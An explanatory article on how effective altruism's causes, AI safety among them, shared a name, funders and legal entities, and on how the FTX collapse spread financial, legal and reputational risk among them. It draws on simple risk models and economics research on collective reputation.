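# Shared institutions and reputational risk in effective altruism and AI safety after the FTX collapse

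## What did effective altruism's causes share before FTX collapsed?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good with given resources. It is partly a field of research into which problems matter most and what works against them, and partly a community of people who give money or choose jobs based on that research. It began in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. According to the organization's *What is effective altruism?*, its staff and those of the careers charity 80,000 Hours coined the phrase "effective altruism" in 2012, when they founded the Centre for Effective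 Altruism. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's own website, reports that it now has tens of thousands of followers in more than 70 countries.

In effective altruism, a cause is a broad problem that people work on or fund, such as global health, animal welfare or AI safety. People in the movement choose causes by looking for problems that are large, tractable and neglected by others. Global health qualifies because money goes far in poor countries: GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500. Nearly 10 billion land animals a year live and die in American factory farms, yet *Effective altruism in depth* puts spending on advocacy against factory farming at only $97 million, compared with about $5 billion for pet shelters. The US government spends around $8 billion a year on pandemic prevention,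 compared with about $280 billion on counterterrorism. The causes chosen this way can be very different. A bednet distributor and a company that makes plant-based burgers, for example, need different skills and face different opponents.

AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, did well under that method because the possible harm was enormous and few people were working on it. Even now, according to the movement's introduction, only a few thousand researchers work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems keep to human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making the systems more powerful. Longtermism, which treats improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, strengthened the case, since a catastrophe caused by AI would also affect every later generation. By the movement's own account, which credits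 it generously, people it had influenced helped to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini, writing for *Fortune* from outside the movement, also describes adherents moving into the leading AI companies, many of them to work on safety.

In November 2022, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in a fraud. The collapse affected causes unrelated to cryptocurrency because by then they shared institutions as well as a way of thinking.

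### The shared layers

Shared infrastructure means anything that several causes use. Effective altruism had several layers of it, and an organisation could be connected to the others through one layer or all of them.

The most visible thing the causes shared was the name "effective altruism". UChicago EA's *About EA*, a student group's page for newcomers, presents global health, AI safety, biosecurity, climate change and animal welfare as example causes of one community. A first-year student who read such a page would see an AI safety researcher and a malaria charity as part of the same community before knowing much about either.

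The causes also shared funders. The philosopher Jacob Bauer, in a short explainer on the movement, writes that it has mobilised tens of billions of dollars, partly because it is popular with a few extremely wealthy donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz's fortune funds Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The newsletter *EA updates for April 2022* (Nash, 2022) called it the largest funder of EA projects in recent years. Open Philanthropy had become the biggest backer of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics, and was an early investor in Impossible Foods, which makes a vegan burger. If this one grantmaker changed its priorities or lost money, it could therefore affect both pandemic researchers and food companies in the same year.

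Some projects were also legally part of the same organisation. Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity hosts projects that have no legal entity of their own, so they do not each have to register, keep accounts and hire lawyers. The main host was Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities in the UK and the US. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) lists the projects EV hosted in November 2022, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact, which taught courses on AI safety, alongside Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, the magazine *Asterisk* and a conference venue called Wytham Abbey. EV had previously been called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a name later taken by one of its projects, which runs EA conferences and the EA Forum and supports EA groups. Robinson, who became chief executive of the US charity after the collapse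 and later of CEA, concedes that the arrangement is "extremely confusing". Different causes had long shared one organisation. An early forum introduction, also titled *What is effective altruism?*, describes groups for fighting poverty, career advice and animal welfare as parts of the original centre.

The Charity Commission, the English charity regulator, found in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that two trustees of the UK charity also held posts in FTX's philanthropy when FTX failed. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its grant programme. The regulator found no evidence that either had acted against the charity's interests, but it did find that their double roles made it unclear, at any given time, whether they were acting for the charity or for the foundation funding it.

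Finally, the causes shared ways of bringing people in. Field-building is recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a problem, through courses, groups, fellowships and conferences, and in effective altruism much of it served all causes at once. A student might join a university group, take an eight-week introductory course, go to an EA conference and ask 80,000 Hours which career would do the most good. Someone who had joined because of global poverty could become an AI safety researcher. Funders supported field-building with this in mind, and the practice continued after FTX collapsed. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support* records that in September 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £240,000 from its global catastrophic risks programme for CEA's work with EA groups.

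The causes also shared an online meeting place, the EA Forum, where one discussion in November 2022 suggests how small the community was. It took place below the statement in which Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues resigned from FTX's grant programme. Former employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm described how they had fallen out with him four years earlier. The recipient of an FTX grant explained why they had taken the money despite doubts about the donor. A contributor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, mentioned that Open Philanthropy was by far the institute's largest funder to date.

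### Sam Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

MacAskill recruited Bankman-Fried to effective altruism after meeting him in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, which the movement calls "earning to give". TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) describes what followed. After working at a Wall Street trading firm, he started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trader, in autumn 2017. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the two planned to donate half the profits to EA causes. Two EA donors provided the starting capital. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. Most of the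 first employees were also effective altruists. In spring 2019 Bankman-Fried added FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade.

Bankman-Fried and effective altruists were open about their connection. He sat on the board of the centre's US charity until 2019, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022). An FTX advertisement carried his photograph and a line about wanting to make "the biggest global impact for good". MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned" with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022, and vouched for him to Elon Musk when Musk was buying Twitter. According to Semafor, Bankman-Fried's money paid for spreading the movement around the world, and his fame helped bring MacAskill and others into contact with powerful people.

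Some of these leaders had heard bad reports about Bankman-Fried. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other managers tried to remove him from Alameda over concerns about his accounting, risk-taking and honesty. He refused to go, and they left with roughly half the firm's 30 employees. People with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. A source told Semafor that the centre's trustees considered the allegations that year and took no action. People disagree about how much blame these leaders deserve, but none of those who raised the alarm says they foresaw a fraud on this scale, and an independent investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of it, as Robinson reports.

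The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 to make grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its launch announcement, FTX Future Fund (2022), named Bankman-Fried as the main source of the money, with major contributions from three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Beckstead ran the fund with a team of three that included MacAskill. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the fund's plans to grant at least $100 million that year and in principle up to $1 billion, with the safe development of artificial intelligence first among its areas of interest. Nash noted that at $100 million a year, the fund would be on a similar level to Open Philanthropy. It gave more than $160 million in less than nine months.

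The grants followed existing ties. TIME counted about $33 million for organisations connected to MacAskill: $13.9 million for CEA, $17.9 million for Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board, and $1.2 million for the Global Priorities Institute, whose advisory board he chaired. The fund gave the movement a second very large donor, which made its income more diverse on paper. But the new donor gave through the same small circle of people, and his wealth depended on a single business.

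### The collapse and its aftermath

The Future Fund's whole team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, as *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the next morning. Later on 11 November, FTX and its affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive.

Bankman-Fried had told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's own assets, but he moved billions of dollars of those deposits to Alameda, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*. On his instructions, colleagues changed FTX's computer code so that Alameda could withdraw effectively unlimited amounts. The money went into investments, property, political donations and the repayment of Alameda's loans. Prosecutors put the customers'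 losses at more than $8 billion. A Manhattan jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. On 28 March 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for FTX Fraud*, 2024), Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion.

A federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. Four years after the collapse, popular media still link him to effective altruism. A new Netflix series about FTX is titled *The Altruists*, and Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026)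 uses his crime to introduce the philosophy.

### Money, legal liability and reputation

The collapse created three risks, which did not always affect the same organisations. The first was the loss of funding. Beckstead and colleagues warned in their resignation statement that the Future Fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. A research group that had hired people because it was promised a grant lost income even if its reputation was unharmed. Having a second funder whose wealth does not depend on the first one's helps reduce this risk.

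A bankruptcy estate can demand that recipients return money the company paid them before it failed, in what is known as a clawback. The legal entity that received the payment is liable, so a sponsoring charity is liable as a whole, whichever of its projects spent the grant. *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) announced that the two Effective Ventures charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503 to settle such claims. Incorporating a project separately limits this exposure, but giving it a separate name does not.

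Reputational spillover is the loss of trust in one organisation because of what another, seen as similar or connected, has done. It can happen without a grant or contract between them. A bednet charity that had never taken money from FTX lost no grant and owed the estate nothing, but a donor who first heard of effective altruism from the trial coverage might still have hesitated to give to it. A separate name could plausibly help against this kind of damage, provided that outsiders do not look into who is behind it. The damage is also harder to measure than a lost grant or a settlement, because donations that were never made do not appear in the accounts.

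## Why does sharing a name, a funder or a legal entity tie risks together?

Correlated risk tends to affect several organisations at the same time. A shared name, a shared funder and a shared legal entity each create it in a different way, and a small illustrative model with hypothetical numbers helps to distinguish them.

### A model of a shared name

Suppose n causes share a name. Each year, each cause has a scandal with probability p, independently of the others. A scandal does one unit of damage to the cause where it starts and s units to each of the others, where s is between 0 and 1. If s is 0, the public judges each cause by its own conduct. If s is 1, a scandal in any cause hurts all of them equally.

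On its own, a cause expects p units of damage a year. Under a shared name it also suffers from the other n − 1 causes, each of which has a scandal with probability p and passes on a share s. Its expected yearly damage becomes:

p(1 + (n − 1)s)

Suppose five causes share a name, each has a 5% chance of a scandal in a given year, and a scandal at one does a fifth as much damage to each of the others. If a scandal does 1 unit of damage to the cause where it occurs, each cause's expected yearly damage is 0.05 × (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.09, which is 80% more than the 0.05 it would face without the shared name.

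The causes also suffer together more often. Correlation measures this, and here it runs from 0, when two causes' damage is unrelated, to 1, when it always rises and falls together. Each possible scandal has a variance of p(1 − p). A cause feels its own scandal in full and every other at a weight of s, so the variance of its damage is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)s²). Two causes have damage in common because each passes a share s of its own scandals to the other, and because both receive a share s from the remaining n − 2 causes. Their covariance is therefore p(1 − p)(2s + (n − 2)s²). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

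(2s + (n − 2)s²) / (1 + (n − 1)s²)

In the example this is 0.52 / 1.16, or about 0.45. The table gives the results for five causes and p = 0.05 as s changes.

| Share of damage passed on (s) | Expected yearly damage per cause | Correlation between two causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The probability p cancels out of the correlation. If people in every cause behaved better, scandals would be rarer, but the causes' fortunes would be just as strongly correlated.

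Sharing a name also means that each cause suffers damage more often, though the damage is usually milder. A cause on its own has a scandal about once in 20 years. The chance that at least one of five causes has a scandal in a given year is about 23%, so under a shared name each cause suffers some damage every four or five years.

Sharing a name increases expected damage by the largest proportion for the causes with the lowest risk of scandal. Suppose a bednet charity has a 1% yearly chance of scandal and shares a name with four causes that each have a 5% chance. The charity's expected damage rises fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, while each riskier cause's rises from 0.05 to about 0.08.

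The model leaves out two risks that matter in effective altruism. If the same few people sit on several boards, one person's misconduct can start scandals in several causes at once, so damage is correlated across causes even when s is 0. The model also leaves out scandals that start with a donor, as the one at FTX did. Adding one such donor to the example, with the same p and s, raises each cause's expected damage from 0.09 to 0.10.

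### Shared funders and shared legal entities

Sharing a funder, by contrast, means that causes lose their funding at the same time, even if none of them becomes more likely to lose it. Suppose that five causes each have their own funder, and that each funder independently has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If one equally reliable funder replaces the five, each cause still has a 5% chance of losing its funding that year, and the expected loss across all five is unchanged. But the chance that all five lose their funding in the same year rises from about one in 3.2 million (0.05⁵) to one in 20.

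Sharing a name exposes each cause to more possible sources of harm. With a shared funder, each cause still has only one source of harm, but all the causes are harmed at the same time. By one standard, a shared funder is safer than five separate ones, because the chance that no cause loses money in a given year is 95% rather than 77%.

The danger of an arrangement depends on more than how correlated the losses are. Suppose each of the five funders paid a fifth of every cause's budget. The causes' losses would be perfectly correlated, since the failure of any funder would cost every cause the same fifth. But the chance of a given cause losing everything would again be one in 3.2 million. A second large donor, as the FTX Future Fund was in 2022, gives this protection only to organisations that take money from both donors and could survive on either one alone.

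Sharing a legal entity, like sharing a name, exposes each project to harm from the others, but the harm comes as debt. Suppose five projects have $2 million each, and someone wins a $5 million claim over the conduct of one of them. If the projects are separate companies, the claimant can usually take only that project's $2 million. If they all belong to one charity, the charity owes the full $5 million, and an even split costs each project half its money. (Insurance and legal restrictions on particular donations can change these sums.) A $2 million claim, however, would wipe out a project that stood alone but cost each of the five projects in a shared charity only $400,000, which all of them might survive. Sharing an entity therefore helps a project survive a small claim, but it lets a large claim endanger every project, as Effective Ventures found after FTX failed.

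### When the benefits outweigh the exposure

Causes share things because sharing saves money and brings in people. In the model, a shared name adds p(n − 1)s to a cause's expected damage. If a scandal costs the cause that starts it a loss of L, sharing pays for a cause when:

benefit to the cause > p(n − 1)s × L

Suppose an organisation hit by a scandal loses 40% of a year's output. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 4 × 0.2 × 40% = 1.6% of a year's output. If output is proportional to spending, that is $80,000 for an organisation that spends $5 million a year. A shared conference, recruitment channel or reputation worth more than that to the organisation would justify the exposure.

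That is a low threshold, which helps explain why sensible people accepted the risk. But it rises quickly under less favourable assumptions. If the public doesn't distinguish between the causes, the break-even benefit is 8% of a year's output. With s still at 0.2, it is 4.8% if the damage lasts for three years at the same level, or 3.6% if there are ten causes instead of five, because each cause is then exposed to nine others.

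Good news can spread too. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), a study of the chemical industry, points out that one firm's success can make a young industry look legitimate and help all its members find resources. These gains count as benefits in the inequality. They may once have been large for a new field like AI safety, because the shared name connected it with charities whose work the public already respected.

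The condition compares averages, which is reasonable if an organisation can recover from a bad year by having several good ones. A small charity with a few months' reserves may close before the good years come.

### When it matters that losses come together

If one of five equally funded causes loses 40% of its income, the other four can make up the whole loss by each giving up 10% of theirs. If all five lose 40% in the same year, none has money to spare for the others, even though the average loss per cause over a century might be the same in both cases.

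Banks faced this problem long before the Federal Reserve existed. Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* describes the New York Clearing House Association, a group of Manhattan banks founded in 1853. In a panic, members short of cash could borrow certificates from the clearing house and use them instead of currency to settle accounts with other members. Borrowers paid the lending banks 6 to 10% interest, which was enough to attract banks with plentiful reserves and discourage others from borrowing without need. The scheme could stretch the group's cash, but it relied on some members having reserves to share.

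Simultaneous losses are also worse when something needs a minimum number of survivors. For example, five organisations might pay for a training programme that closes if three of them drop out in the same year. If each has its own funder with an independent 5% chance of failing each year, three or more lose their funding together about once in 860 years. If all five share one such funder, the programme closes about once in 20 years, even though the expected number of organisations that lose their funding is the same.

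Thresholds do not always make sharing more dangerous, and whether an organisation survives a scandal elsewhere can depend on how the public divides the blame. If s is 0.2 and the loss is 40%, the scandal reduces a cause's output for the year by 8%. An organisation that can absorb a 10% cut survives this without closing anything, though the shared name slows its growth somewhat. If s is 0.5, the same scandal reduces output by 20%, and the organisation may have to dismiss staff.

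### A shared name as a pledge of quality

In the model so far, p, the chance of a scandal, is fixed. Economists who study brands have been more interested in how a shared name changes behaviour, and some think it makes people behave better.

*Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) considers a firm that already sells one product and wants to launch another, which is an experience good, meaning that buyers learn its quality only by using it. Any firm can say that its new product is good, but a firm that puts its established name on the product also takes a risk, because disappointed buyers may conclude that both products are bad. If the new product had a different name, they might still believe that one of the two was good. The established name works like a bond, money that someone puts up as security and loses by breaking a promise. If the bond is large enough,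 buyers can believe the promise.

In the model, the pledge works because s is above zero. If a scandal in one cause could never hurt another, a shared name would give a donor no reason to trust a new cause more than they would trust a stranger. The spillover reduces each cause's output by 1.6%, but it also gives the name its value.

The argument applies only partly to effective altruism. Wernerfelt's firm owns both products and bears the whole loss if it abuses its name. When an AI safety group uses a name that bednet charities helped to make respectable, much of the reputation it risks belongs to other people. Donors are also worse placed than customers to judge quality, because they do not use the bednets they pay for and may wait many years to learn whether the AI safety research they funded was any good. A charity can therefore waste money for a long time without forfeiting the bond,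 though a fraud forfeits it in a week.

Later work suggests the pledge is less reliable than it seemed, even for firms. Hakenes and Peitz's *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* shows that a firm using one name for several products may still choose low quality some of the time. Sharing a name can also hurt the older product. Rasmusen (2016) cites research on a brand whose existing customers bought less of the original product after a new one with the same name failed.

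Small organisations have another reason to share a name. *The Economics of Collective Brands* starts from the problem that buyers may know very little about a small producer's record, which gives the producer little reason to invest in quality. If many small producers sell under one name, buyers have more evidence to go on. Similarly, a three-person research group has hardly any record to show donors, and a known name can persuade them to consider it.

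### Collective reputation and free-riding

Most causes in effective altruism have separate managers, so together they are more like a profession or an industry than one firm with two products. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published in a journal in 1996) models how the reputation of such a group depends on its members and affects them in turn. Tirole assumes that outsiders see each member's past conduct imperfectly. If they saw it perfectly, they would have no use for the group's reputation, and if they saw none of it, no member would gain by behaving well.

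Tirole's model has three types of people. Some are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest, whom he calls opportunists, do whichever pays. An employer meets one of them and decides whether to offer a job that requires trust or a less valuable one that does not. The employer may discover that the person has cheated before, but may also miss it. In the simplest version, an opportunist stays honest if:

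G < δx(B − b)

Here G is the gain from cheating, x is the chance that an employer discovers past cheating, B − b is how much more the trusted job is worth to the worker, and δ is how much the worker values the next period relative to this one. Cheating is more tempting when exposure is unlikely or being trusted is worth little.

Opportunists stay honest if employers trust people with clean records, because a clean record is then worth having. If employers distrust everybody in the group, a clean record brings no benefit, so opportunists cheat, which justifies the distrust. Both situations can sustain themselves. Individuals therefore have more reason to behave well when their group already has a good name.

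Tirole then asked what happens after one year in which cheating is so profitable that everyone does it. Those who cheated now have stained records and less to lose by cheating again. Employers cannot tell how long someone has been in the group, so they suspect innocent newcomers too. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers also do better by cheating, so they cheat, and the next generation faces the same problem. In this version of the model, the group never recovers, even after all the original cheaters have left, and a one-period crackdown has no lasting effect.

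In Tirole's model, newcomers suffer because outsiders cannot distinguish them from their predecessors, so anything that proves they arrived later would help them. A new name can do this, but only if people with bad records cannot adopt it too. The model should not be read as a prediction about effective altruism after FTX, for two reasons. Every member cheats in the model's bad year, while the FTX fraud involved a handful of people. The permanent damage in the model also depends on slow replacement of members, and student groups replace theirs every few years.

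A shared reputation also invites free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. In the example with five causes, the cause that starts a scandal loses 40% of a year's output and the other four lose 8% each, for a total of 72%. When a cause decides how much to spend on accountants or background checks, it has a selfish reason to consider only its own 40% and ignore the 32% that the others would lose.

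In *Collective Brand Reputation*, Nocke and Strausz (2022) combine the two sides of the argument by distinguishing a global player, whose decisions affect every product under a brand, from local players, who each affect one. In a hamburger chain, head office is a global player and the manager of a single restaurant is a local one. Customers can judge head office better by pooling evidence from many restaurants, which makes it harder for head office to neglect quality. But each restaurant has little effect on the pooled reputation, so its manager is more tempted to neglect quality. In 2014, after an undercover report on poor hygiene at Burger King outlets in Cologne, the company tried to blame the individual outlets, but German customers blamed the brand.

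This trade-off limits how large a shared brand should be. With four products, Nocke and Strausz find that a single brand is best if the players care a great deal about the future, two brands of two products if they care moderately, and four separate brands if they care little. Separate brands also do better unless the local players' share of the revenue exceeds their share of the costs. In effective altruism, a large grantmaker or the Centre for Effective Altruism resembles the head office, and a student group or small charity resembles a restaurant. A common name can therefore help outsiders judge the large institutions while weakening the incentives of small ones.

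*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) uses a model of two firms to show that a shared reputation can sometimes encourage effort. A firm with an excellent individual reputation may stop investing, because another success would hardly improve customers' opinion of it. Under a collective brand, customers remain less certain about each firm, so good work can still improve their opinion. Over the long run, free-riding discourages effort, so a collective brand works best when firms are fairly impatient. It also suits fields that require specialised knowledge and in which most members probably have it.

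### Reputation as a commons

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called the same problem a "reputation commons" in a 2002 book chapter. A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody can easily keep others from using, such as a fishery or a pasture. According to Barnett and King, firms share a reputation commons when one firm's actions affect how observers judge another. A single accident can damage this shared reputation, whereas overfishing usually takes many boats.

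Observers sometimes treat all members of a group alike because it is easier, not because they believe all of them are guilty. When the US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. Activists may boycott a famous company even if its suppliers treat workers no worse than its rivals' suppliers do. In both cases a firm with an excellent record can suffer for what others did, so persuading people of its innocence would not be enough to protect it.

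*Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a paper on European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, one whose quality depends on the worst contributor, like a sea wall with one low section. If that is right, a careful charity does little for the group's reputation by becoming even more careful. It would do more by helping the least careful member improve or by getting it to leave.

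### Why joint exposure can strengthen or weaken monitoring

Organisations that suffer for one another's mistakes have a reason to watch one another. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to regulate themselves. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying that each company licensed to run a plant was "a hostage of each other licensee". Chemical firms also responded to a disaster, the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India, by creating the Responsible Care programme. Barnett and King found that one chemical firm's accidents did more harm to other firms after Bhopal, and that this harm shrank after the programme began.

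Accidents can do less harm to other firms without plants becoming safer. Responsible Care relied on members to report on themselves and could not expel those that fell short. Research reviewed by Yue and Ingram found that the program did not reduce its members' pollution and that firms in heavily polluting sectors were more likely to join. A heavily polluting firm gains more than a clean one from appearing responsible. In the model, public relations can lower s, the share of damage that spreads, without changing p.

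The New York Clearing House had much stronger powers. Members had to keep high reserves and report their condition every week, and the clearing house could audit a bank's books at any moment, for instance after hearing a rumour. Existing members voted on new ones, and a bank that refused to help others in a crisis could lose its privileges or its membership. According to Yue and Ingram, membership reduced a bank's failure rate by 56%, after allowing for the possibility that sounder banks were more likely to join. The clearing house had 50 to 60 members in one city, and bankers knew enough about the business to value one another's assets.

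An earlier version of the scheme, in which the clearing house pooled its members' reserves, had gone badly. Cautious banks got no reward for contributing, and reckless banks could take risks while relying on other banks' reserves. Charging interest on emergency loans removed much of the temptation to do so.

In the model, with five causes and s at 0.2, a shared name multiplies each cause's expected damage by 1.8. To offset this, monitoring would have to cut the yearly chance of a scandal from 5% to below 2.8%, a reduction of about 44%. If the public blamed all causes equally, the reduction would have to be 80%. The clearing house's 56% reduction would be enough in the milder case, but it concerned bank failures rather than charity scandals, and few charities would let their neighbours audit them because of a rumour.

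Self-interest gives a cause only part of the motive to do this work. A cause that prevents a scandal at one of its neighbours saves the whole group 72% of a year's output but keeps only 8%, one-ninth of the benefit, for itself. Each cause will therefore be tempted to leave the checking to the others. *Sustaining Group Reputation*, a laboratory study, separated the effects of two remedies that groups have and individuals lack: sharing information within the group and punishing members who let it down. Both require somebody to make a sacrifice for the rest of the group.

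Joint exposure can also give people a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a charity finds evidence of fraud at another organisation with the same name. If it reports the fraud, it will lose support worth 8% of a year's output. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that the fraud will come out later and the loss will be 16%, which makes the expected loss 4.8%. A purely self-interested charity would stay silent, although the fraud would continue and its victims would lose more. The charity has a stronger reason to report if the public gives credit to organisations that expose misconduct, or if it believes the truth will almost certainly come out.

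Effective altruism before 2022 had some of the conditions for good monitoring. Its leaders knew one another, and warnings about Bankman-Fried reached several of them in 2018. But they had no right to inspect a private trading firm's accounts, whereas the clearing house could inspect a bank's, and anyone could call himself an effective altruist. The leaders could have refused Bankman-Fried's money or stopped praising him in public. Either step would have immediately hurt their own projects, while mostly protecting other people.

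## Do scandals elsewhere spread to organisations that did nothing wrong?

Skandia, a Swedish insurance company, went through three scandals in the early 2000s. In one, close relatives of its top managers got apartments at very low rents. Customers began withdrawing money from Skandia's mutual fund company, which had done nothing wrong. Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve published a study in 2009 of how the damage spread. Greve writes in *Skandia Scandal*, his summary for INSEAD Knowledge, that customers also punished fund companies owned by other insurers, although those insurers were innocent too.

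The kind of owner an innocent fund company had therefore predicted its losses. Customers had no evidence against the other insurers, but they seem to have grouped insurer-owned funds together and trusted them all less. The case resembles FTX more closely than most because the wrongdoing happened at the organisation behind an innocent one. However, Skandia controlled its fund company, whereas a donor does not control the charities it gives to.

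### Contagion and competition among companies

Innocent companies can lose market value when another firm in their industry is accused of misconduct. In *When an industry peer is accused of financial misconduct* (2021), Lavie and a co-author studied 242 American software firms between 1991 and 2001, when the US financial regulator brought 16 enforcement actions in the industry, all for misrepresenting accounts. The co-author summarised the results in *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain* (INSEAD Knowledge). Over three days, after allowing for the returns investors would have expected anyway, accused firms lost 31% of their value on average, or $447 million, while other firms in the industry lost 2%, or $78 million.

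An innocent firm's percentage loss was only about 6% of the guilty firm's. But a typical firm had about 76 rivals, and if each lost the average amount, their combined loss was about $5.9 billion, 13 times that of the firm that had misled investors.

Contagion lowers the value of innocent firms because investors suspect them of similar misconduct, while competition raises it because customers who leave the accused firm still need software and may buy it from a rival. To separate the two effects, the researchers scored how far each firm's products overlapped with those of the accused firm, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). An innocent firm with an overlap of 0.59 lost about $19 million more than one with the average overlap of 0.26. Above about 0.9 the effect reversed, and the five or six closest rivals gained value. Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in those rivals after an accusation,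 while banks and insurers, which the researchers considered less sophisticated investors, did not.

Other research on companies also finds that one firm's misconduct can hurt or help its rivals. Paruchuri and Misangyi found that financial misconduct at one firm reduced the value of innocent firms in the same industry (described in Fryer 2014, *Study shows that when firms behave badly, whole industry may suffer*). *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* adds that rivals gain in industries with little competition and lose in competitive ones, and that contagion is worse for firms that outsiders find hard to assess. Outsiders also find many charities hard to assess.

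A scandal can spread through a shared label, such as a country of origin, as well as through a shared industry. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2022) combines data on individual firms' products with official inspection reports to study the 2008 scandal over contaminated Chinese dairy products. It finds that the scandal did sizeable damage to Chinese firms whose products were not contaminated.

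### The guilty charity

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Post-Scandal Apologies From Nonprofit and Commercial Organizations* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2022) found that people judge charities more harshly than companies for the same offence. Studies of companies may therefore understate how much a scandal harms a guilty charity. There is much less evidence on whether people also apply this harsher standard to related charities that did nothing wrong.

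Oxfam, a British aid charity, lost regular donors quickly in February 2018, when newspapers reported sexual misconduct by its staff in Haiti. Supporters cancelled 1,270 direct debits between a Saturday and the following Monday, compared with about 600 in a normal month, according to UK Fundraising's *Direct debits cancelled as Oxfam Haiti scandal gathers pace* (2018). Donors kept leaving after March, when Oxfam's fundraisers had assumed that everyone who was going to leave had already left. Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018) reported that in six months the charity lost as many regular donors as it would normally lose in a year.

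### Affiliates that share the name

The United Way case is a better test of whether scandal spreads through a shared name. United Way of America was a national body that let about 2,200 regional charities use its logo, trained their staff and supplied publicity material. In return, they paid it at most 1% of the donations they raised, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Its chief executive, William Aramony, resigned under pressure in 1992, and a court later convicted him of stealing more than $1.2 million from it.

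Local United Ways had not taken the money, but they were the ones asking the public for donations. They raised an estimated $3.04 billion in 1992, 4.1% less than in 1991 and the first fall in at least 20 years. JTA's *Drop in United Way Campaign Means Cutbacks in Jewish Social Services* attributes the fall largely to the economy and mentions the scandal only as a possible factor. The Los Angeles branch, for instance, publicly distanced itself from the national body and still expected to miss its target by $2 million, but the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Appeals for More* (1992) notes that the region also had high unemployment. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the shortfall was due to the Aramony scandal.

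The national body suffered far more, because its affiliates distanced themselves from it. During their 1992 campaigns, they told donors that they were independent of headquarters and would spend the money locally. Withholding dues was an easy way for a local charity to show donors that it was different. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that a year later only 890 of the 1,400 previously dues-paying affiliates had paid, and that headquarters had cut its budget from $30 million to $21 million.

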